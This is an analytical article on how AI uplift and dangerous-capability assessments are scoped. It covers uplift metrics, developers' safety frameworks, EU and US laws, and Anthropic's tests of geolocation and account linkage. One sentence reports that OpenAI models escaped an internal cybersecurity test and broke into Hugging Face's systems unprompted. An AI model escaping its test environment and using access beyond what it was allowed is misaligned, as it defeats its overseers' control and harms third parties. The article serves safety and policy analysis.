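# Narrow and broad scope in published assessments of dangerous AI capabilities and uplift

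## What an uplift assessment measures and what its scope includes

An uplift assessment examines whether an AI system makes it easier for people to cause serious harm, such as by attacking with a biological weapon or hacking a power company's network. AI developers carry out these assessments before releasing a model, and government institutes and outside researchers also conduct them. The results influence whether a developer releases the model and with what safeguards.

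Nobody can test every way of causing harm, so two competent teams can test the same model on different routes to harm and reach opposite conclusions. In an Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science wrote attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) scenarios. Some had access to an unreleased model and others had only a search engine, and the experts who graded the plans did not know which. The model's help met the study's test for "material uplift" only in the radiological scenario. A team that ran only the biological part would therefore have reported no material uplift, while one that ran only the radiological part would have reported a problem that needed fixing before release. Amazon retrained the model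 and updated its content filters.

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run uplift studies. One warned that finding no uplift on one route does not let anyone "rule out all the other pathways that you didn't study".

### Pathways, uplift and marginal risk

A harm pathway is the sequence of steps by which an actor causes a particular harm, such as choosing a target, getting materials, making a weapon and delivering it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a scheme for grading developers' safety policies, gives developers credit for breaking their pathways into separate, measurable steps. The actor can also be an AI model. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026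 and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without a malicious user directing them.

Uplift is the change in what an actor can do with an AI system, compared with the same actor without it. The baseline is whatever the comparison group can use, often the internet without a chatbot. Despite its name, uplift can be zero or negative, since a chatbot can waste people's time or mislead them. For that reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the neutral term "treatment effect". It also notes that OpenAI has used "uplift" for the improvement from one model version to the next, which is a different quantity that doesn't involve people.

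Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what existing tools already make possible. Unlike uplift, it concerns society as a whole, so it depends on how many people would try to cause harm and what defences they would meet. It also depends heavily on which existing tools are used as the baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which deals with models that anyone can download, allows for several baselines, including older technology and closed models that stay on the developer's servers. If a downloadable model helps a novice far more than a search engine does, but equally able chatbots are already cheap and widely available, its uplift over the search engine is large while its marginal risk may be close to zero. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this argument and adds that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically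 with such baselines. The argument holds only if the existing chatbots answer the same requests. If they refuse, and users can train the refusals out of the downloadable model, that model can add risk even though it is no more capable.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a different baseline, a world in which attackers get no significant benefit from AI. It defines marginal risk as the risk added when every attacker in the scenario uses AI fully. Marginal risk therefore includes the risk from everything that older models already made possible.

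### Four sources of evidence

Dangerous-capability evaluation is the broad name for testing whether an AI system can do tasks that matter to a severe harm, with or without human participants. The cheapest version is the model-only test, in which researchers give the system questions or tasks and score its answers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes one example, a set of 322 questions by virologists about practical laboratory know-how. Researchers can rerun such a test on every new model, but it does not show whether a person would understand the answers or manage to act on them.

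In red teaming, people play the adversary and search for harmful uses or failures. A single success is valuable because it proves that the failure exists, but it does not establish how often an ordinary user would reach the same result. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) also criticizes these exercises because they tend to stop as soon as harmful text appears, and because the reports rarely include what the same people could have done with a web search.

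Uplift studies make that comparison by randomly assigning people to a group with AI or a group without it. The groups are then alike on average, so any gap in their results must come from the AI or from chance. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The weak point of such studies is that researchers can't recruit actual terrorists, so they use students and professionals, who have different motives and much less at stake.

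Only records of actual misuse, such as incident reports and developers' logs of how customers use their models, show what real attackers do. But an attacker who used a chatbot might have done just as well without it, so *Principles and Guidelines* treats usage logs as evidence of correlation only. Incident records also cover only past events. Zhang similarly says that MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of the tactics seen in real computer intrusions, is better suited to investigating past attacks than to reasoning about people who have not yet acted. A lack of recorded incidents may mean that no one attempted misuse or that no one detected it.

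### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

An uplift study with a yes-or-no outcome produces two numbers. Call the share of people who succeed without AI p0, and the share who succeed with it p1. There are two common ways to express uplift:

difference = p1 − p0

ratio = p1 / p0

If success rises from 5% to 10%, uplift is 5 percentage points, or a factor of 2.

The choice between them matters more than it may seem. A rise from 50% to 55% is also 5 points, but only a factor of 1.1. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is a factor of 2 and a mere tenth of a point. For the number of extra attacks that succeed, the difference is what counts: if n people make an attempt, AI adds n × (p1 − p0) successes on average. With 1,000 attempts, that means 50 more successes when the rate goes from 50% to 55%, and one more when it goes from 0.1% to 0.2%. (AI may also raise n, by drawing in people who would otherwise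 never have tried. Neither formula captures that.)

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, partly because it has no units and so allows comparison between very different tasks. This is reasonable for success rates but less reliable for experts' quality scores, where the ratio depends on where the scale begins. If a plan improves from 2 to 4 on a scale of 0 to 10, its score doubles. On a scale of 1 to 11, the same improvement is from 3 to 5, a factor of about 1.7.

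The ratio also fails when nobody in the comparison group succeeds, because p0 is then zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the AI has given someone an ability they lacked altogether, and want the closest scrutiny for such cases. That is sensible if the comparison group's true success rate is zero. But if none of 20 people succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% (at 95% confidence), so a small comparison group can produce an infinite ratio by chance.

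Some assessments also report an odds ratio, which is the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it, where the odds are p / (1 − p) for a probability of success p. The odds ratio is close to the plain ratio of success rates when success is rare, but the two differ more when success is common. For example, a rise from 50% to 75% is a factor of 1.5 but an odds ratio of 3. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of novices answering biology questions with and without large language models (the systems behind chatbots), gives a headline figure of 4.16 times greater accuracy with the models, alongside an odds-ratio confidence interval. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a gain of about 12 percentage points, or a factor of roughly 3.4. All of these figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "4.16 times" cannot tell that the assisted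 novices still failed more than four times in five.

### The six choices that make up scope

p0 and p1 depend on six choices, which together make up the scope of an assessment: the kind of harm, the actor, the steps, the baseline, the AI system with its elicitation, and the measured outcome. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and effort used to bring out a model's full ability.

As a harmless example, suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps people repair a broken tractor. They recruit 200 people with no mechanical training, show each of them a tractor with an electrical fault, and ask for a written diagnosis within three hours. Half can use only the internet, and the other half can also use the chatbot. In the internet group, 20% name the right fault, compared with 50% in the chatbot group. The uplift is 30 percentage points, or a factor of 2.5. These numbers and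 the ones that follow are made up.

The kind of harm an assessment covers corresponds to the kind of breakdown in the tractor study. If the fault were a slow hydraulic leak instead of an electrical one, the chatbot's knowledge of wiring diagrams would not help, because finding the leak takes a torch and patience. Both groups might score 20%, and the headline result would be "no uplift".

**Actor.** If farm mechanics were given the same electrical fault and 90% of them found it unaided, AI could raise their success rate by at most 10 percentage points. CSIS compares an actor's skills and resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place, to which AI may add a few more; the mechanic starts near the top. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states may get less relative uplift than amateurs, but that even a modest improvement could matter more when backed by specialist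 staff and advanced laboratories. Many developers define the actor vaguely. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve companies and found labels such as "low-skilled" without a description of what such a person knows. Gupta and colleagues were more exact. Participants in their biological scenario needed at least one college course in a relevant life science and could not have finished a degree in the field.

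**Steps.** Diagnosing a tractor's fault is only one step in repairing it. The repairer also has to order the right part, remove a rusted panel, fit the part and put everything back. If almost no one can remove the panel, 6% of one group and 8% of the other might end up with a working tractor, so the 30-point difference in diagnosis would become a 2-point difference in repairs. CSIS compares two biology studies with a similar pattern. One found a large gain in writing laboratory protocols, and the other found no significant gain in completing the laboratory work.

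**Baseline.** Suppose the researchers take the internet away from the comparison group and leave it only a printed manual. The group's success rate falls to 5%, and uplift rises to 45 points even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The internet, which the chatbot group still has, accounts for 15 of those points. The baseline can also change unintentionally. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines increasingly build AI into their results, so an "internet-only" group may be getting AI help anyway.

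**AI system and elicitation.** If the participants could send the chatbot photographs, the chatbot had the tractor's workshop manual, and people spent a day learning to use it, the 50% might become 70%. An organiser of one laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, noted that such trials measure the model's ability together with the participants' skill in using it. In that trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image. The system can also change while researchers are studying it. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees saw a model begin to refuse more requests after an update, though its name stayed the same.

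Finally, the researchers could keep the same task but measure a different outcome. If a mechanic grades each write-up for how convincing it is, fluent chatbot prose may score well even when it names the wrong fault. If the researchers time people instead, they might find that the chatbot halves the hours needed even if everyone eventually succeeds, which a count of successes would not show.

A study can be narrow in one of these respects and broad in another. A study of a single type of weapon, for example, may still cover every step from planning to use. The Amazon study covered four types of weapon and much of the pathway for each, from getting materials to deployment in three of the scenarios. But the attacker in its biological scenario was a lone amateur with $7,500, and the outcome was experts' grades for plans that nobody carried out. Its finding of no material biological uplift therefore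 applies to plans written by such an amateur, and does not show how much the same model would help a trained team or someone doing laboratory work.

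## How safety frameworks and laws choose the harms to assess

AI developers usually choose which harms to assess long before anyone designs a test. They publish the choice in a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous abilities a company will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the company says it will add safeguards or restrict a model. Laws in the European Union, California and New York now also define the risks that large developers must address, and the legal lists differ from the companies' own.

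### OpenAI's five criteria

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests every covered model for three kinds of capability, which it calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

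OpenAI considers a risk plausible if it can identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm. This criterion alone would exclude very little, since it is easy to describe how a capable model might contribute to a bombing or a rigged election.

The requirement that a risk be measurable excludes more harms. OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm. In 2025 it concluded that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and it also pointed to physical barriers such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a separate list of Research Categories, where it works on tests and threat models (accounts of who might cause a harm, and how) but sets no formal thresholds. These capabilities are hard to test, but under this requirement a harm can leave the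 main list for that reason even if it is neither unlikely nor mild. The only material uplift in the Amazon study was in its radiological scenario, and OpenAI has no formal threshold for that kind of harm.

OpenAI defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. The bar applies to the worst plausible outcome in a category, not to every incident. OpenAI includes biological capability because an epidemic could kill thousands, and the same tests also help assess the risk of a smaller attack that kills five. But if no plausible event in a category reaches the bar, the whole category is excluded, even if smaller events are common. OpenAI's definition leaves open whether to add up losses from repeated events, such as a type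 of fraud that costs $50 million each time and happens 10,000 times a year, for a total of $500 billion.

A "net new" outcome is one that people could not bring about with the tools available in about 2021, before chatbots were widely used. The scale, the actor and the cost all count, so an old type of attack can qualify if AI enables someone to carry it out who could not have done so before. The fixed date matters because small increases add up. If each of ten successive models raises an amateur's chance of success by one percentage point, each looks harmless compared with its predecessor, but the tenth raises the chance by ten points compared with 2021.

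OpenAI considers marginal risk later, when it chooses safeguards. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Several companies have similar provisions, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that these could let standards fall across the whole industry.

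The last criterion requires that people feel the harm immediately, or that no feasible remedy exists once it has happened. A cyberattack that shuts down a power grid easily meets this criterion. Slow harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in the news, are less likely to meet it because society has years to respond. Applying the criterion to them means guessing whether society would respond.

OpenAI's treatment of AI self-improvement shows how much judgement goes into applying the criteria. OpenAI argues that a sudden acceleration in AI research could produce new dangers faster than people can find and control them, and that this might be impossible to undo. This is a serious concern, but the harm is indirect, and the pathway to thousands of deaths is much less specific than the one for a biological weapon. OpenAI still accepted self-improvement, while rejecting persuasion in the same revision.

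### Persuasion leaves one list and joins another

Persuasion was a tracked category in the first version of OpenAI's framework. When OpenAI dropped it in April 2025, Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit the criteria and referred to its definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It said it would deal with persuasion by other means, including its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

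Persuasion meets at least two of the criteria fairly easily. A persuasive model could plausibly help someone manipulate an election, and researchers can measure whether people change their minds after talking to a model. Severity is harder to establish. A disinformation campaign could contribute to a riot or a war, but it would do so through the decisions of many other people, and it would be hard to tell how many of the deaths were due to the model. The exclusion is therefore defensible under OpenAI's rules, but it means that no result on a persuasion test, however alarming, can trigger the framework's safeguards before a release.

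A year later, in May 2026, OpenAI brought manipulation back in a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published to show how it complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the first three categories, but it describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing beforehand. A framework can therefore list a harm without requiring a pre-release test with a threshold.

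When OpenAI (2026) published the new document, it called the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, so the two lists coexist. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the framework's highest threshold for cybersecurity. In the 2025 text, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

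OpenAI was still using the April 2025 list three months after the announcement. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released on 17 November, organises capability tests under the same three tracked categories. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes passages in which OpenAI rates both versions of the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities. The more capable version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also OpenAI's first public release to reach High for AI self-improvement.

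### Actors and severity in the company thresholds

OpenAI's framework has only two levels, High and Critical. High means that a model significantly increases an existing type of risk, and Critical means that it creates a new type with no ready precedent. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

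The thresholds cover novices working on known weapons and experts working on new ones, but not trained people working on known weapons. A model that is no use to beginners but saves a team of trained biologists six months of work on an existing agent would meet neither description. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI puts a CBRN model that "lowers barriers to experts" in the lowest of three tiers. This might be reasonable if such teams would succeed anyway, but as noted in the previous section, a small improvement can matter more for people with good laboratories.

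OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which is more informative than "low-skilled", but evaluators can still interpret it in very different ways. One team could recruit people who have taken a single biology course and another could recruit recent biology graduates, and both could claim to be testing the threshold. The category also covers both biological and chemical weapons, but OpenAI prioritises biological evaluations, because the potential harm is greater, and uses the results as indicators for chemical weapons too. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology could therefore be rated too low.

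The Preparedness Framework defines its cybersecurity thresholds mainly by what the model can do and specifies little about who is using it. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plan and execute new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. The Frontier Governance Framework uses nearly the same wording but adds small organisations as the actor at its middle tier. Tests with amateur hackers and with an experienced criminal group could both be relevant to the High threshold, even though they measure different things.

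Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also separates known from new weapons. Its CB-1 threshold concerns non-novel chemical and biological weapons and individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 concerns novel weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of past catastrophes, and more capable actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Both require the potential for catastrophic damage, so a poisoning with a handful of victims meets neither threshold. The pairing of actors and weapons is close to OpenAI's and has a similar gap, but CB-2 includes teams with resources, whereas OpenAI's Critical threshold refers only to "an expert". This difference affects whom evaluators should recruit, since a team can divide up work that one person would have to learn from scratch.

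The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a single threshold for uplift with CBRN weapons, which covers actors with low to medium resources and does not separate known weapons from new ones. It therefore treats nuclear and radiological weapons the same as biological ones, which OpenAI does not do. The framework also has a threshold for harmful manipulation, a kind of harm that OpenAI had removed from its own framework five months earlier. For misuse, Google DeepMind defines severity as additional expected harm at a "severe scale" but gives no number of deaths or dollars, so outsiders would find it hard to show that a given harm was large enough to count.

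Two companies could therefore test the same model competently and publish different lists of concerns simply because only one of them tracks manipulation. None of the three has a separate threshold for conventional weapons such as guns and explosives.

### What the laws cover

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act limits this term to risks that are specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists the same four risks.

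The code also requires signatories to consider possible harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and to decide which other systemic risks their model might pose. Damage to mental health or privacy could qualify, even though neither is among the four specified risks. The code excludes harms that stay local and harms that much weaker models could cause just as well. The Act also exempts AI systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

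California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is narrower and more exact. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. These thresholds are far lower than those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For example, an attack that killed 400 people would meet SB 53's threshold but not the framework's definition of severe harm.

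Under SB 53, a harm that is large enough must also come about in one of these ways: the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; it evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The oversight condition excludes many harms. If a criminal directs each step of an attack on a hospital network with a chatbot's help, the attack does not fit the definition, even if it kills 60 people. The definition also excludes human-directed attacks with conventional weapons and influence campaigns run by people.

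The law also exempts information that is publicly available in a similar form from sources other than AI models, and lawful activity by the federal government. The first exemption sets a baseline of what people can find without AI models, so a model's instructions do not count if a library book contains the same ones. This could miss cases in which the model helps by explaining the instructions or correcting a user's mistakes.

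New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through a CBRN weapon or through criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. Later amendments brought the law close to California's wording and lowered the threshold for deaths or serious injuries to 50 people. A developer that already assesses the harms in California's definition therefore has little to add for New York, which also leaves out most of the harms that California omits.

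### Categories first, threat models second

OpenAI does most of its detailed thinking about causal pathways after choosing a category of harm. For each tracked category, it develops a threat model that identifies specific risks and sets the thresholds. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews and approves the threat model. A risk must already have a causal pathway and a plausible threat model to qualify for tracking, but a rough outline is enough at that stage, and the detailed version stays within the category's boundaries. The detailed version can take a long time to develop. In the GPT-6.2 card, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI said it was developing four representative scenarios to prepare for the Critical biological threshold, which it had set 19 months before.

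It matters whether a team starts from a harm or from a category of capability, because real plans cross category boundaries. A group that wants to steal a dangerous material from a laboratory might use a model to identify an employee with money troubles, win that person's trust over months of messages, and write a convincing delivery order. A team that began with the theft and worked backwards would list these steps and might find that the model helps most with winning the employee's trust. A team that began with the heading "biological and chemical capabilities" would be more likely to test the model's scientific knowledge. It could find no uplift there and miss the model's help with gaining trust.

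*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, grades the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero for commitments to find previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on categories fixed in advance. The median score for risk identification as a whole was 16%, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 47%.

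Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. OpenAI's safety staff might well look for new pathways that aren't in its framework, but outsiders would have no way to know and no promise to hold the company to.

There are still good reasons for a short, fixed list. If a company tests every model for the same categories of harm, readers can see whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one, which is how thezvi could compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6. A company that chose the harms separately for each release could pick the ones on which its model looked safe. A fixed list also makes promises easier to enforce. The SaferAI researchers note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.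 A promise to hold back a model that reaches a stated threshold is much easier to check than a promise to consider all serious risks. Tests are also expensive, so a company with a long list may test each harm only superficially.

These advantages depend on the list staying fixed, but a company can rewrite its own list. OpenAI removed persuasion and demoted nuclear and radiological capabilities in a single revision. It published a change log with reasons, which the SaferAI researchers consider necessary for outsiders to tell legitimate adaptation from weakening. Fixed thresholds can also become uninformative as models improve. Thezvi points out that OpenAI has no level above Critical for cybersecurity, so the rating cannot distinguish a model that has just reached Critical from a much more capable successor.

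The EU code's approach seems the better compromise. Its four named risks let regulators compare companies, and the duty to search for others can bring in pathways that nobody listed in advance. Its weakness is that the developer still conducts the search and judges which of the risks it finds are systemic.

### One invented harm under each set of rules

Suppose six people with no medical or technical training want to turn the public against a common heart medicine. They use a model to hold tens of thousands of personalised conversations with patients in several countries, and they plan and supervise the campaign themselves. Over a year, 30 patients who stopped taking the medicine die, and the extra hospital care costs $200 million.

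| Rules | Is this kind of harm on the list? | Is it large enough? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No, persuasion left the list in 2025 | No, the bar is thousands of deaths or grave injuries | No test required |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, as harmful manipulation | No minimum stated for this category | Mainly monitoring after release |
| Anthropic, CB-1 and CB-2 | No, both concern weapons | No, both require catastrophic potential | Outside both thresholds |
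| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes, as harmful manipulation | Probably not "severe scale" | The company looks for the ability, but this case is probably below the threshold |
| EU code of practice | Yes, as harmful manipulation | No death count, but the risk must be able to spread at scale | The developer must assess manipulation |
| California, SB 53 | No, people directed the campaign | No, under 50 deaths and $1 billion, and arguably not a single incident | Outside the definition |
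| New York, RAISE Act as amended | No, for much the same reason | No, for much the same reason | Outside the definition |

Even if the campaign had caused 60 deaths rather than 30, it would not meet California's definition, because people directed it and persuasion is not one of the listed routes to harm. If the same six people had instead used the model to help them release a known chemical weapon, killing 30, the kind of harm would be on every list in the table. The death toll would still be under 50, but the rules concern what a model could contribute to, and a model that can help amateurs carry out one such attack could probably help them carry out a larger one.

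## Adding conventional weapons and intelligence targeting to the assessment

Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no separate threshold for these weapons. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argued that a narrow focus on the hypothetical dangers of CBRN weapons had distorted the whole policy debate and hidden what armed forces were already doing with AI.

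Khlaaf and colleagues were mainly concerned about ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance), the military work of finding and tracking people and things, often in order to strike them. AI companies train commercial models on huge amounts of personal data, which they scrape from the internet or buy from brokers. Data that helps an advertiser guess what someone will buy can also help an army work out where that person lives. They argued that a model trained on such data retains some of it, and that attackers can extract parts of it by querying the model. A ban on selling the data to a hostile state would then achieve little if the state could still use the model.

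Khlaaf and colleagues also objected to the remedies that the focus on CBRN had encouraged. These included a US rule that developers report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a proposal to restrict the release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Neither affects personal data, which they wanted governments to consider keeping out of training sets. They suggested that armed forces might need models entirely separate from commercial ones.

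Their evidence only partly supported their argument. Their main examples were Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems that they linked to a large civilian death toll in Gaza. They acknowledged that none of these is a foundation model, the type of general-purpose model behind chatbots. Many of their other examples were proposals or sales pitches. In 2024 they could show that armed forces wanted such tools, but not that chatbots had made it easier to locate people.

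### Severity as a reason to put biology first

Developers have a good reason to prioritise mass-casualty weapons, because a pathogen, unlike a bomb, can keep spreading from person to person long after an attack. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, criticises AI companies for neglecting terrorists, but it quotes the usual rationale for this priority, which concerns catastrophes that devastate vast numbers of people.

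The strength of this argument depends on how much AI increases each risk. Suppose AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million people by one in 10,000. That adds 1,000 deaths a year on average. If AI also makes an insurgency that kills 2,000 people a year 5% deadlier, that adds another 100 deaths a year. With these made-up numbers, biology deserves most of the testing budget. But if the added chance of an epidemic is only one in a million, the average falls to 10 deaths a year and the insurgency matters more. Nobody can settle how large the added risk is with current evidence. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that scientists do not yet agree on how much risk AI poses in biology.

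Boko Haram's insurgency in Nigeria is of that size. It has killed more than 35,000 people in about 17 years, according to Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*. That is roughly 2,000 a year. Together, these deaths would exceed OpenAI's threshold for severe harm many times over.

Severity is therefore a good reason to test biology first, but other weapons are still worth testing, especially when the tests are easier to run. Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND told The Irish Times that nobody can test biology end to end, because that would mean letting someone build a bioweapon. By contrast, a researcher can check in seconds whether a model has correctly identified where a photograph was taken, without handling anything dangerous.

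### Finding people from their posts and photographs

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, published on 10 September 2026, describes tests covering parts of the "kill chain", a military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The company tested four of its Claude models and some Chinese models that anyone can download, chiefly Kimi K3.

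Anthropic argues that the cost of analysis protects most people from intelligence agencies more than secrecy does. Information about them is often online or for sale, but skilled analysts have to search and combine it. If a model can do that work cheaply, an agency can afford to look for many more people, and small groups can do what only agencies could do before.

The first test was account linkage. The models had to work out which accounts on four social media and messaging platforms belonged to the same person, and to sort the people into those of interest, their close associates, and everyone else. Anthropic used AI to write posts for two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata, and built 200 tasks from the posts. It rated 68 tasks as easy, 68 as medium and 64 as hard, based on factors such as the number of accounts and how few clues connected them.

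Anthropic scored both parts with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For account linkage, precision is the share of the model's proposed links that are correct, and recall is the share of the real links it finds. A model that linked every account to every other would have perfect recall but a low F1, because most of its links would be wrong.

Claude Mythos Preview came closest to the best score the data allowed. Kimi K3 did about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones. Scores were closer together on the task of sorting people, where Mythos Preview was again first, Sonnet 5 was last, and Kimi K3 was about level with Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

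No human analysts attempted these tasks, so Anthropic could compare the model with people only on time. A typical sample has about 37,000 words, which would take a person two and a half hours to read. Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes. For 1,000 samples, the reading alone would take one analyst more than a year. But if someone had to check every link the model proposed, the checking could use up much of the time saved. Anthropic treats the scores only as a guide to the differences between models, partly because the invented posts were repetitive and unnatural.

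For the photograph test, Anthropic gave the models 6,000 real pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, hid the recorded locations, and asked where each picture was taken. The models could not search the web. Mythos Preview had a median error of 37.0 km, so half of its guesses were closer than that. Anthropic got similar results with pictures newer than the models' training data, so the models had probably not just memorised the answers.

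Anthropic compared the models with humans using published results from 458 matches of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of street scenes. The top 0.01% of players had a median error of 151 km, compared with 1,714 km for players in a much lower division. Anthropic concludes from this that the best models are approaching superhuman ability. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the players and the models saw different pictures. Players could look and move around in each scene, which helped them, but an arbitrary stretch of road may offer fewer clues than a picture that someone chose to take and share. Testing a few expert players on the same photographs would show how much of the gap is due to the pictures.

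In the third test, the models had to use one week of Twitter posts to estimate where 1,697 users lived. The posts came from a public 2010 dataset with usernames removed, and the models could use a restricted web search. Always guessing New York, where many of the users lived, gives a median error of 727 km. The models were off by 20 to 31 km.

| Model | Photographs: median error | Photographs placed within 1 km | Posts: median error |
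|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |

Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 have almost the same median error on photographs, but Kimi K3 placed far more of them within 1 km of the correct location. The number placed within 1 km matters more to someone trying to find a particular house, since an error of 40 km is about as useless as one of 400 km.

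The Twitter results are less dramatic by the stricter measure of placing a user within 1 km of home. At least one of the six models did this for 135 users, or 8%. Of those, 95 had more or less given their location away, for example by naming a street or a student dormitory. Another 17 revealed it through slang, local events, sports teams and similar clues, and Anthropic attributes most of the remaining 23 to luck. A patient reader would probably have noticed most of the same clues, but the model reduces the work of reading everybody's posts to find the few people who are careless.

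Anthropic also tested whether the models had memorized information about these users during training. Given only the pseudonyms of 185 people, the models did no better than always guessing New York, so they had located people from the posts they were given. This supports Khlaaf and colleagues' view that general-purpose models can assist surveillance, but it weakens the case for one of their remedies, removing personal data from the training set, which would not have prevented these results. Models may still have memorized information about other real people, particularly those with many web pages about them.

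The two works also treat errors differently. Khlaaf and colleagues worried about armed forces acting on wrong answers. In Anthropic's tests, a wrong answer lowers the model's score, making it look less dangerous, but an army that trusted the answer might bomb the wrong building. Even Mythos Preview was off by more than 1 km for over three-quarters of the photographs. To measure that danger, a test would have to record how often a model is confidently wrong and whether its users notice.

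### Writing software for simulated drones

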